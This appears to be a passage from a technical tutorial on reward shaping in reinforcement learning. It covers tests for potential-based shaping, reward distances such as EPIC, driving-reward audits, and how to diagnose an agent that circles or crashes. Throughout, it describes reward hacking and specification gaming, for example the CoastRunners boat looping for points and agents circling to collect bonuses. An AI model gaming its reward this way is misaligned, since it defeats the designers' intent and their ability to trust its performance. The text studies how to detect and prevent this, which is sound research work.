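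The search can raise false alarms. In the six-cell corridor, an agent earned 0.05 from a potential-based term each time it bumped into the wall, but this was harmless because every other policy collected the same total from that term. The designer must still compare the discounted return of a profitable loop with that of finishing the task from the same state. In tasks that never end, such as walking, the desired behaviour is itself a profitable loop, so the designer can run the search once with R and once with R + F and check that the same loop is best in both.

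If moves have uncertain outcomes, the agent cannot be sure of completing a loop, so the designer has to compare the average rewards of whole policies. If positions and speeds vary continuously, a program can search only a coarse grid of states and may miss a loop that falls between the grid points.

### Potential-based shaping as a gradient

Other tests examine F alone to see whether any potential function could have produced it. Jenner and colleagues derive such tests by treating potential-based shaping as a gradient. On a hillside, the height gained between two points is the same by every path. If the potential Φ is the height of each state, the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the discounted version of the change in height from one state to the next.

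Jenner and colleagues call a reward conservative if all infinite paths from the same state have the same discounted total. They prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the potential-based ones with a bounded Φ. A designer cannot check every infinite path, so they adapt the curl, a local test for gradients in vector calculus, to rewards.

Their version compares two paths, each two steps long, with the same start and end. The curl is the discounted total of F along one path minus the total along the other. A potential-based term always gives 0, because both totals equal γ²Φ(end) − Φ(start). So a single pair with a non-zero curl proves that F is not potential-based.

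Zero curl everywhere proves that F is potential-based only if, after any two moves out of the same state, the agent can reach a common state with one more move. The three rooms don't meet this condition. From room 3, the robot can walk to room 2 or slide to room 1. Its next move can take it from room 2 to room 1 or 3, but from room 1 only to room 2. The only two paths the test can compare go from room 2 back to room 2, one through room 1 and the other through room 3. Ignoring discounting, F totals 0 on both, so the test does not detect the chute.

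Suppose the robot can also wait in a room, with no shaping reward for waiting. It can then get from room 3 to room 1 in two steps either by walking back or by taking the chute and waiting. Walking back loses 4 in shaping rewards and taking the chute loses none, so the curl is no longer zero and the test detects the mistake.

Tasks with a goal usually also violate the condition. If one move ends the episode and another leads away from the goal, the two paths can't reach the same state in one more move.

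Jenner and colleagues' second method avoids this problem. It splits any reward on a finite set of states and moves into a potential-based part and a remainder with zero divergence. The divergence at a state is the weighted total reward on the moves out of it minus γ times the weighted total reward on the moves into it. The designer chooses the weights, which must be positive, and each choice gives exactly one split. If the remainder of F is zero, F is potential-based.

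For the three rooms, with equal weights and no discounting, the potential-based part comes from potentials of 0, 1 and 2. The remainder is 1 for each step forward, −1 for each step back and 2 for the chute. Around the loop it adds up to 4, which is all of the shaping reward in a lap. The designer made a mistake on only one of the five moves, but the method spreads the remainder over all of them because it minimizes the remainder's weighted sum of squares. The split therefore measures how much the loop gains but does not show which move to correct.

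The potential Φ is unique if γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop. If γ = 1, adding a constant to Φ leaves the shaping reward unchanged, so many potentials fit it.

### Why failing the test shows only a risk

Jenner and colleagues count F as safe only if it leaves the best policies unchanged for every base reward and every set of transition rules that uses only the allowed moves. They prove that only potential-based terms are safe, provided that whenever a state has two possible next states, different actions could lead to them. A term that fails the test could therefore do harm in some task, but not necessarily in the designer's own. For example, the corridor's bonus of 0.2 for each step right fails the test but is harmless.

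A designer who knows the transition rules can use a more precise condition. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the changes to a reward that keep the same actions optimal in a known environment. The new reward R′ qualifies if there is a function Ψ on the states such that, for every state s and action a,

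E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

where E is the average over possible next states. The two sides must be equal for the actions that were optimal under the old reward, and for no others. Ψ is then the best return available from each state under R′.

In the corridor, the designer can set Ψ to the return from walking right. With a bonus of 0.2, Ψ is 1.2 in cell 4 and 1.28 in cell 3. Going left from cell 4 is worth 0.9 × 1.28 = 1.15, which is below 1.2, so the condition holds there. It also holds in the other cells. With a bonus of 0.3, Ψ is 1.3 in cell 4 and 1.47 in cell 3. Going left from cell 4 is worth 1.32, which is above 1.3, so the condition fails and the bonus creates an exploit. This check gives a definite answer, but the designer practically has to solve the task to do it.

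### The distance between two rewards

For larger tasks, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues propose a distance between rewards called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). They designed it to compare a reward learned from data with the true one, but a designer can also use it to compare R with R + F.

The first step removes any potential-based part by replacing each reward with

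C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. Suppose a potential-based term raises Φ(s). This lowers the reward for every move out of s, including the average that the formula subtracts, so the two effects cancel. The term with s′ cancels the effect of Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

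The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance.

On a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a rescaled, shaped version that looked quite different. Two other rewards were 0.27 apart, although they had the same best policy when every move succeeded. One included a large penalty for stepping off a cliff, and if the agent could slip, only that reward made a detour the best policy. A positive distance can therefore reflect a difference that has no effect in the designer's environment.

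A small distance does limit the harm. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent which perfectly optimises the wrong reward loses at most

16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ)

times the distance, where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the rewards and K depends on how well the sample covers the moves that the optimal policies make. In practice this limit can be too loose to help. On a grid with 100 cells and 4 actions, sampling every combination of cell, action and next cell equally guarantees only that K is at most 40,000. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 then gives a limit of at least 640,000, although no two policies can differ in return by more than 200.

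EPIC can also miss an exploit if the sample leaves out the states where it occurs. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward of a maze except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. When they sampled moves from an agent acting at random, Mirage was 0.017 away from the true reward and a reward learned by regression was 0.036 away, so the learned reward looked worse. But agents trained on the learned reward averaged a true return of −5.5, while those trained on Mirage averaged −30.4. Sampling from a mixture of random and expert behaviour raised Mirage's distance to 0.397. EPIC can miss a shaping exploit in the same way, since a trained agent may spend most of its time in states that a random one rarely visits.

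EPIC also misses the effect of step costs and survival bonuses because it ignores any constant added to every reward, even though such a constant matters when the agent can end the episode. To detect the effect, the designer has to represent the end of the episode as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives 0 under both rewards, so that the constant no longer applies to every move.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that EPIC's first step uses rewards for impossible moves, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward can have arbitrary values for these moves because nobody trained it on them. Their alternative, DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment, but some of the moves it uses are still not quite realistic. Jenner and colleagues' split uses only moves the environment allows.

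*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC's guarantee for covering only fully optimised policies. It proposes a family of distances that give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss for any pair of policies. Computing these distances requires the environment's transition rules, so they are less useful to a designer who doesn't know those rules exactly.

### Eight checks and nineteen driving papers

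Designers can test F separately only if they wrote it as a separate term, and many write only a single reward. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) offers eight checks that also work on a single reward.

| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of acting instead of measuring outcomes, and the designer has no good reason to think this is safe |
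| Order of preference | People clearly prefer one outcome, but another has the higher return |
| Tolerance of risk | Taking a gamble has the higher return at odds that people would reject |
| Loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward encourages |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until an agent performed well |
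| Incomplete description | The designer has not stated the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or when episodes end |

Failing any of the first five checks reveals a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning. Only the check for loopholes needs a trained agent.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They judged that 13 used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for overtaking or for staying near the centre of its lane. Some of these terms could discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes applies even when a car changes lanes to get away from an erratic driver.

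They examined ten of the papers closely, usually with help from the designers, and found shaping in eight. None of the eight distinguished the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policies. Readers therefore have to guess which terms are shaping before they can apply the curl test.

Knox and colleagues checked the order of preference by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through the trip. They could estimate both undiscounted returns for nine of the ten rewards. In seven of those, the crash had the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

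Another example is the reward from the original paper on CARLA, a driving simulator. In Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, the car earns 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It loses 2 for leaving its lane completely and 0.00002 for the maximum collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, driving 500 metres and crashing earns 501, while staying parked earns 0. Discounting would not reverse this order, because the car earns the progress rewards before it incurs the penalties.

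The other two rewards favoured parking over a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues tested them with uncertain ones. They calculated the success rate p at which driving and parking have the same value:

G(parked) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash),

where G is the return. This is the break-even condition for attempting a task, applied to driving. In one of the two papers, a car has to cross an intersection. It gets −1 in total for waiting until time runs out, 0.8 for crossing and −10.1 for crashing halfway. Then

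p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83.

Driving therefore has the higher value if the car completes more than about five crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one crash every 0.11 kilometres. The other reward required 1.02 kilometres per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that even a car that met this stricter requirement could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

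The same equation gives the collision penalty that the intersection reward would need to meet a human standard. Matching the drunk teenager would mean driving roughly 2,000 kilometres, or making about 100,000 crossings, per crash. Each crossing is worth 1.8 more than waiting, so the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

A beginner facing such a penalty would probably learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the best penalty for learning depends on how well the car currently drives, whereas the true reward defines the task and should not change with the car's skill. A designer could start with a policy that already drives fairly well. Or the designer could set the true penalty at a level people would accept, begin training with a much smaller one and raise it as the car improves, similar to the schedule for the Solo12 robot's penalties.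 Knox and colleagues did not test either suggestion on a driving reward that passes their checks, and they recommend doing so in future work.

### Designing by trial and error

Eight of the groups that Knox and colleagues contacted explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had trained an agent, looked at the results and adjusted the reward until the agent drove well enough. This can remove obvious exploits, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no agents driving in circles. But it tests the reward only with the algorithm and settings used in those trials.

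In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how much a reward's success depends on those choices. They used a small grid called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

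Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such reward functions, using the Q-learning algorithm. They ranked the functions by the true score the agents accumulated over 2,000 training episodes, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They also compared four algorithms on a group of 107 functions. The table gives the correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated.

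| What changed | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, six pairs | −0.08 to 0.25 |

One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, the agent's average score was between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

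Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a reward, so some of these differences may come from exploits that exist at one discount factor but not another. Changing the learning rate cannot change which policy is best, so the low correlation there must come from how quickly or reliably the agents learned.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of participants added shaping.

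Value iteration showed that 83% of the submitted rewards had a best policy that matched the true optimum when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. A designer who checks a reward before training should therefore include the hardest layout the agent will face.

Many of the mistakes came from ranking states by how good they seemed, which 83% of participants did. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink, even though the order looks reasonable.

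A rough calculation for the hardest layout, where the food is nine steps from the water, shows why. The agent often becomes thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back. On an average trip, it takes about six steps out for a reward of 0.3 each, eats for about four steps at 1 each, and takes six steps back at −1 each. The trip earns slightly less than 0 in total, while an agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 on most steps. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

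Some participants also discarded rewards that worked better than the ones they submitted. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with the algorithm DDQN, while the submitted one scored about 1,000. But the researchers tested the rewards with standard settings, and some of the submitted ones may have worked better with the settings their designers chose.

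The percentages come from one small task and may not hold for professional projects, where designers have more time. But when Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they too had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

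## After a failure, is the shaping term or the base objective to blame?

When a trained agent circles, stalls or crashes, the fault may lie in the shaping reward F, in the base reward R, or in training that failed to find the good policy both rewards favour. Each fault needs a different repair. Rewriting F won't help a robot whose base reward favours crashing, and longer training only makes an agent better at exploiting the shaping reward. The designer can often tell the faults apart by comparing the returns of the failed policy and a better-behaved one under R and under R + F.

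### Comparing two policies under two rewards

The designer first needs to record the base reward R and the shaping term F separately at every step. Verma recommends saving each reward component for every training episode, along with the version of the reward code, so that the designer can later see which component the model exploited. Published work often omits even the total return. Of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only three reported the trained agents' return. In the other five, it is hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from the learning algorithm.

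The designer then chooses a reference policy that people would clearly prefer to the suspect one, such as a scripted controller, a human demonstration or an agent trained without F. The reference doesn't have to be optimal. If the suspect policy has the higher return under R, then R is at fault because it gives more reward to the worse behaviour. If it has the higher return only under R + F, then F is at fault because the shaping reversed the order. If it has the lower return under both, training failed to find a policy that already had a higher return.

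A robot stands 20 steps from a door that gives a reward of 10 and one step from a hole that gives a reward of −2. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The designer adds a bonus for every step on which the robot moves. Under the reference policy, the robot walks straight to the door.

| Rewards | Suspect behaviour | Suspect, R | Reference, R | Suspect, R + F | Reference, R + F | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
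| R includes a cost of 1 per step, F is 0.05 per move | Falls into the hole | −3.00 | −9.95 | −2.95 | −9.04 | Base reward |
| No step cost, F is 0.3 per move | Circles forever | 0 | 8.26 | 30.00 | 13.72 | Shaping |
| No step cost, F is 0.05 per move | Circles forever | 0 | 8.26 | 5.00 | 9.17 | Learning |

A video of the robot circling would look the same with either bonus. At 0.3 per move, circling is the best policy under the training reward, while at 0.05 the robot gets stuck circling even though another policy would earn more of that reward.

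For the robot that falls into the hole, the diagnosis depends on how the designer splits the reward between R and F. If the designer had added the step cost only to make the robot hurry, it would belong in F. Under R alone, walking to the door would then return 8.26 and falling would return −2, so the shaping would be at fault. Designers should therefore write down the split before they see a failure. To decide where a term belongs, they can ask whether it should still count when they judge the finished robot.

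The suspect policy can also score best under R but not under R + F. Suppose R includes the step cost of 1, and F gives 1 per move. The two cancel, so walking to the door is worth 8.26 under R + F and falling is worth −2. If the robot still falls, the base reward favours falling and training also failed to find the policy that scores best under R + F.

A clear shaping fault doesn't rule out a learning failure. Suppose there is no step cost or discounting, each episode lasts at most 100 steps, and the bonus is 0.3 per move. A robot that circles for the whole episode earns 30, and one that walks straight to the door earns 16, so F has reversed their ranking under R. But a robot that circles for 80 steps and then walks to the door earns 40, so the robot that only circles has also failed to learn the best policy under R + F.

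These comparisons need enough episodes to average out chance. Verma warns that an accuracy near 50%, measured on 36 questions, has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 500 questions, the margin falls to about 4 points. Starting both policies from the same states also makes the difference between them less noisy.

An average can hide a fault that affects only some episodes. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies trained with a learned reward that scores images of the robot's work. Their success rate rose during training, but they also acted on the wrong object more often. In most early failures, the robot made little progress and scored low, while handling the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-object failures. A designer who compared only average returns would see an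 improvement and miss the wrong-object failures. *CriticHack* recommends checking how the reward scores the policy's own failures before training begins.

### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of this kind of disagreement. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

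J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. With a bonus of 0.3 per move, R and R + F are a hackable pair, because R ranks walking to the door above circling and R + F ranks them the other way round.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another under the designer's reward but lower under the true one. If the designer rewards only the attic, the two rewards form a hackable pair, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true rewards are 1 and 2.

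Few pairs of rewards pass this test when the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair is then unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Otherwise, some small change to a policy raises its return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

So a designer who knows that the pair R and R + F is hackable still knows little about whether F will cause a failure. The corridor bonus of 0.2 per step right was harmless, but it makes the pair hackable because, with the bonus, pacing forever scores higher than dawdling and then finishing. To attribute a failure, the designer needs the two policies that matter in practice, the one the agent learned and one that people prefer.

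Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse and colleagues' standard too restrictive and instead define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is much like the reference policy here. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy produces a lower true return than the base policy's. A mediocre agent that still beats the base policy on true return is therefore not reward hacking.

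*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a system that maximises average speed could have cars block the on-ramps to a highway, because the cars already on the highway would move faster while others waited.

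A low true return doesn't prove reward hacking, because an agent can also fall below the base policy when training fails. With the robot that circles for 0.05 per move, for example, the designer still has to check whether it scores higher than the base policy on the reward it was trained on.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar comparison to repair a faulty reward. They collect preferences between episodes from the trained policy and episodes from a reference policy, then learn a correction to add to the reward. When the reward ranks a pair wrongly, their method tends to lower the reward in the rejected episode instead of raising it in the preferred one. This suits rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, which they argue is the usual fault. On several simulated tasks, including traffic control, the method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

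### Editing the unwanted behaviour out of an episode

A designer without a reference policy can edit a recorded episode instead. Knox and colleagues suggest taking an episode that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Calculating both returns under R and then under R + F shows whether the loophole is already in R or appears only when F is added.

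Suppose the robot with the bonus of 0.3 makes an eight-step loop and reaches the door on step 28 instead of step 20. Under R, the recorded episode returns 7.62, and the edited episode, with the loop removed, returns 8.26. Under R + F, the recorded episode returns 14.98 and the edited one 13.72, so the shaping makes the return higher with the loop than without it. With a bonus of 0.05, the recorded episode returns 8.85 under R + F and the edited one 9.17, so the shaping would not explain the loop.

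The edited episode must be physically possible. A bicycle may leave a circle with a different speed and lean than it had on entering, so a designer can't always cut out the circle and join the ends. In a simulator, it is safer to go back to just before the unwanted behaviour and run a better controller from there.

Luck can also mislead the designer. If a car overtakes on a blind bend and nothing is coming, the recorded episode scores higher than an edited one in which the car waits. The reward may still favour waiting on average, because overtaking sometimes ends in a crash. The designer can correct for luck by running both choices many times from the same moment and comparing their average scores.

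### Retraining without F, or continuing without it

The designer can also remove F and train a new agent. If the unwanted behaviour disappears and the agent completes the task, F contributed to the failure. But the agent may learn nothing without F, and then the designer still doesn't know whether F was exploitable.

Even if the behaviour does disappear, F may not have changed the best policy. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) shows how a distance reward can trap an agent without changing the best policy. The agent earns 1 if it ends an episode at the goal, and otherwise loses an amount equal to its final distance from the goal. Reaching the goal is still the best outcome, but in a maze the agent may first have to move away from it. In two simulated mazes, agents trained on this reward with the algorithm PPO never succeeded.

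An agent that stops at a wall 2 metres from the goal earns 0 under R and −2 under R + F, while an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 under both. Since R + F favours reaching the goal, it is correct to call this a learning failure. That diagnosis doesn't show that F is helping, and in this case F created the trap at the wall.

Removing F would probably not have solved the mazes either, since two methods designed to learn from the goal reward alone rarely found the goal. A different shaping reward did work. Trott and colleagues ran two attempts from each starting point and rewarded each for ending closer to the goal than to the other's endpoint. They also mostly excluded the attempt that ended closer to the goal from training unless it had reached the goal. These two changes kept the agent from settling at a dead end, and it found the goal in all five runs.

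Retraining results also vary from run to run. Verma calculates that if the results of identical set-ups have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, reliably detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 16 runs of each version, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 99. A few runs are enough when removing F raises the success rate from 5% to 95%, but not when the change is small.

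A test that takes less compute is to continue training the failed policy with F switched off. If the agent soon starts completing the task, R favours the task and F was preventing the agent from learning it. If the agent continues as before, R may favour the unwanted behaviour, or the agent may be getting no reward differences to learn from. A robot that circles far from the door receives 0 under R whatever it tries nearby, so it can keep circling even though reaching the door would earn 10.

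After the designer removes F, algorithms that estimate future rewards may still value circling at 30, and the agent's behaviour will partly reflect that old estimate until training corrects it. The agent may also have almost stopped trying random actions. The designer should re-estimate the values under R and restore some exploration before concluding that R is at fault.

To distinguish an exploit from a trap, the designer can run the opposite experiment, starting with a policy that walks to the door and continuing training with F switched on. With a bonus of 0.3, the robot should eventually abandon the door once it discovers that circling earns more, but with a bonus of 0.05 it has no reason to. A good policy can also deteriorate because the continued training is unstable, so the designer needs a control run with F off.

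These tests are harder to interpret if F changes during training, so the designer should score both policies under the same saved version of F. Bahrpeyma points out that even when potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, learning can be unstable and a learned source of advice can be inaccurate in states the agent newly reaches. Bahrpeyma also recommends runs in which F stops updating, which would show whether the changes in F cause the trouble.

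Some failures have nothing to do with R, F or the learning algorithm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other sources, including missing observations, simulator bugs, unsuitable actions, errors in handling the end of an episode, and faulty evaluation. Verma describes a language model, trained to answer questions with a search tool, that kept failing on questions that needed several searches because it ran out of turns. Raising the limit to four turns improved its accuracy on these questions by about 15 percentage points. If a reference policy that should work also fails under R, the designer should check the environment before changing the reward.

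### The boat in the lagoon

The procedure gives two different answers for the best-known example of an agent going in circles. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress around the course. The experimenters assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

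The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, OpenAI reports that it scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. Its average score was also 20% higher than that of human players, but that figure alone would not prove that circling scores more than racing, since the humans were presumably trying to win the race as well as to score points.

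Suppose human players average 100 points and the boat 120. The experimenters describe no shaping of their own, so the base reward R could be the game's score and the shaping term F could be zero. The boat then outscores the humans under R, so the base reward is at fault. Alternatively, R could be a reward for finishing and F the points for hitting targets. The boat then earns nothing under R, but if finishing is worth less than 20 points, it still outscores the humans under R + F, so the shaping is at fault.

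OpenAI presents the case as a misspecified reward function. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the points for targets a shaping reward that changed the best policy. There is a good argument for calling them shaping, because the targets lie along the route and presumably encourage players to follow it. A human who already wants to finish the race can use the targets as a guide, but the agent had no such aim.

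Knox and colleagues state that a loophole implies reward shaping, because it reveals a mismatch between the behaviour with the highest return and the behaviour people want. But a reward can also create a mismatch by measuring the outcome badly. Popov and colleagues' robot arm earned a lifting reward by flipping the brick over, because the program measured height from the wrong point. That reward would have been faulty even if lifting the brick had been the whole task. In another example, from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics.

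If the true reward must describe exactly what people want, every such reward can still be called "shaping." Knox and colleagues' claim is then true by definition, but it no longer helps a designer decide what to change.

A practical way to settle the CoastRunners case is to imagine removing the supposed shaping, the points for targets. OpenAI describes no separate reward for finishing, so the agent might then have had no reward at all, and the designer would have had to write a base reward for the race. On that evidence, the base reward was at fault in the experiment as OpenAI ran it. Still, the shaping interpretation explains how people could mistake the score for a measure of racing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that people often misjudge how small rewards accumulate, giving the example of a racing agent that loops through checkpoints.

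### Diagnosing from symptoms alone

Some researchers look for faster diagnostics that need no reference policy. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write shaping rewards for small simulated tasks and tested whether automatic warnings could help the models correct them. In one grid task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It completed the task only about 5% of the time.

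The arithmetic fits a shaping exploit. Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so an agent moving forward on every step would earn a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. Turning earns nothing, so the total falls to about 1.5 if every fourth action is a turn and about 1 if every second action is. Reaching the goal in this kind of task usually earns at most 1 and ends the episode. The agent would therefore earn more by moving in any fairly wide circle than by reaching the goal.

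Removing this reward and retraining would not have revealed the exploit. Agents trained without shaping succeeded in only 2.3% of episodes, so the designer would have seen an agent fail both with and without F. Agents trained with a human-designed shaping reward succeeded in every episode counted at the end of training, so the task was learnable, and a policy from those runs could have served as the reference.

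Wang and colleagues warn the language model of possible reward hacking when the average shaped reward in a trial run exceeds 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. They describe this rule as a heuristic, not proof, and an agent that is still learning can also trigger it. Suppose the agent earns 0.3 for picking up the key and 0.3 for opening the door, once each, but hasn't yet found the goal. Its average reward is 0.6 and its success rate is zero, so the rule raises a warning. A reference policy that finishes would earn 1.6, which shows that the agent just has more to learn.

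False alarms of this kind may explain why success on KeyCorridor, another grid task, rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched off the warning. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because each version had only three runs and other repetitions of the standard set-up, with the warning on, averaged from 35% to 87%. Raising the shaped-reward threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 did not solve the problem. It increased success on the key-and-door task from 80% to 99% but reduced it on KeyCorridor from 74% to 48%, again with large variation between runs.

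The rule always raised false alarms on tasks where a simulated body has to run or hop. These tasks have no success condition, so the program always recorded success as false, while average rewards on one of them were around 2,000. The language model responded to the warnings by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule on these tasks with a check for falling or stagnant returns, which ended the false alarms but produced no reliable improvement.

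The warnings may also have contributed less than the list of common reward mistakes that came with them. On the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 98% of the time when the language model received the warnings and the list, 88% when it received the list and the training results but no warnings, and 69% when it received only the results. The difference between 98% and 88% was too small to be conclusive with ten runs per version.

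Verma gives a table of symptoms and causes for the search agent. The agent's reward combined answer correctness with four other terms: a reward for basing the answer on the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and invalid tool calls. In the version Verma recommends, a correctness gate makes these terms count only to the extent that the answer is right.

| Symptom | Suggested cause | Evidence |
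|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while accuracy falls | The correctness gate is missing or too weak | A completed run without the gate did worse |
| Accuracy is good but does not carry over to new questions | The reward for using the retrieved text is missing | The test run ran out of memory at about step 618 |
| The agent searches far too often | The penalty for excessive searching is missing | Verma paused the test run at about step 250 |
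| The program scores answers wrongly | The format of the tool calls has drifted | Verma lists no test run |

The test for the penalty on repeated queries had not yet run. Verma acknowledges these gaps and calls the table a design hypothesis. Four other experiments, which changed the structure of the reward or the training method, gave clearer results. Verma stopped one of these early at about step 600, after the agent had collapsed.

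Even a finished table would let a designer infer the missing term from a symptom only if nothing else caused that symptom. Each experiment shows only what goes wrong when a term is removed. In one of the structural experiments, Verma rewarded correctness alone, and the agent also searched far too often. All four other terms were missing in that run, so excessive searching doesn't show that a missing search penalty is the cause.

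Verma's account of the run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps shows how to test a competing explanation. The reward in that run was the sum of the five terms, and by step 1,000 accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. When training collapsed, many answers had become so long that the program cut them off. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the original limit could not have been the whole explanation.

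## How can a bonus be rebuilt so that repeating it earns nothing?

The simplest way to stop an agent from collecting a bonus repeatedly is to give the bonus only the first time in each episode. The delivery robot in the corridor could earn about 50.3 by stepping on and off its checkpoint forever, but a one-shot bonus limits what it earns from the checkpoint to 1. The agent then needs a record of whether it has already received the bonus, because the reward depends on it. A one-shot bonus can still change which policy is best, although its effect on any policy's return is limited.

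### Why the agent needs a flag

So far, the robot's state has been its position. A one-shot bonus gives the robot 1 the first time it enters the checkpoint and 0 after that, even though the position and the move are the same. This breaks the assumption behind standard learning algorithms that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Suppose the robot uses Q-learning, which keeps one value estimate for each action in each cell. It has just entered the checkpoint, and the door, worth 20, is ten steps away. With γ = 0.99, walking on is worth 0.99⁹ × 20 = 18.27. Stepping off the checkpoint and back on would delay the delivery by two steps and reduce its value to 17.91. But if the robot has so far entered the checkpoint only once per episode, every entry has earned 1. It therefore estimates the value of stepping off and back on at 0.99 + 17.91 = 18.90 and turns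 around, even though a second entry in the same episode earns nothing.

Each entry that earns no bonus lowers this estimate. Once fewer than about 37% of the entries behind the estimate earned the bonus, walking on looks better again. The robot then enters the checkpoint only once per episode, so every new entry earns the bonus and the estimate climbs back up. The robot can alternate between re-entering the checkpoint and walking on for as long as it keeps learning.

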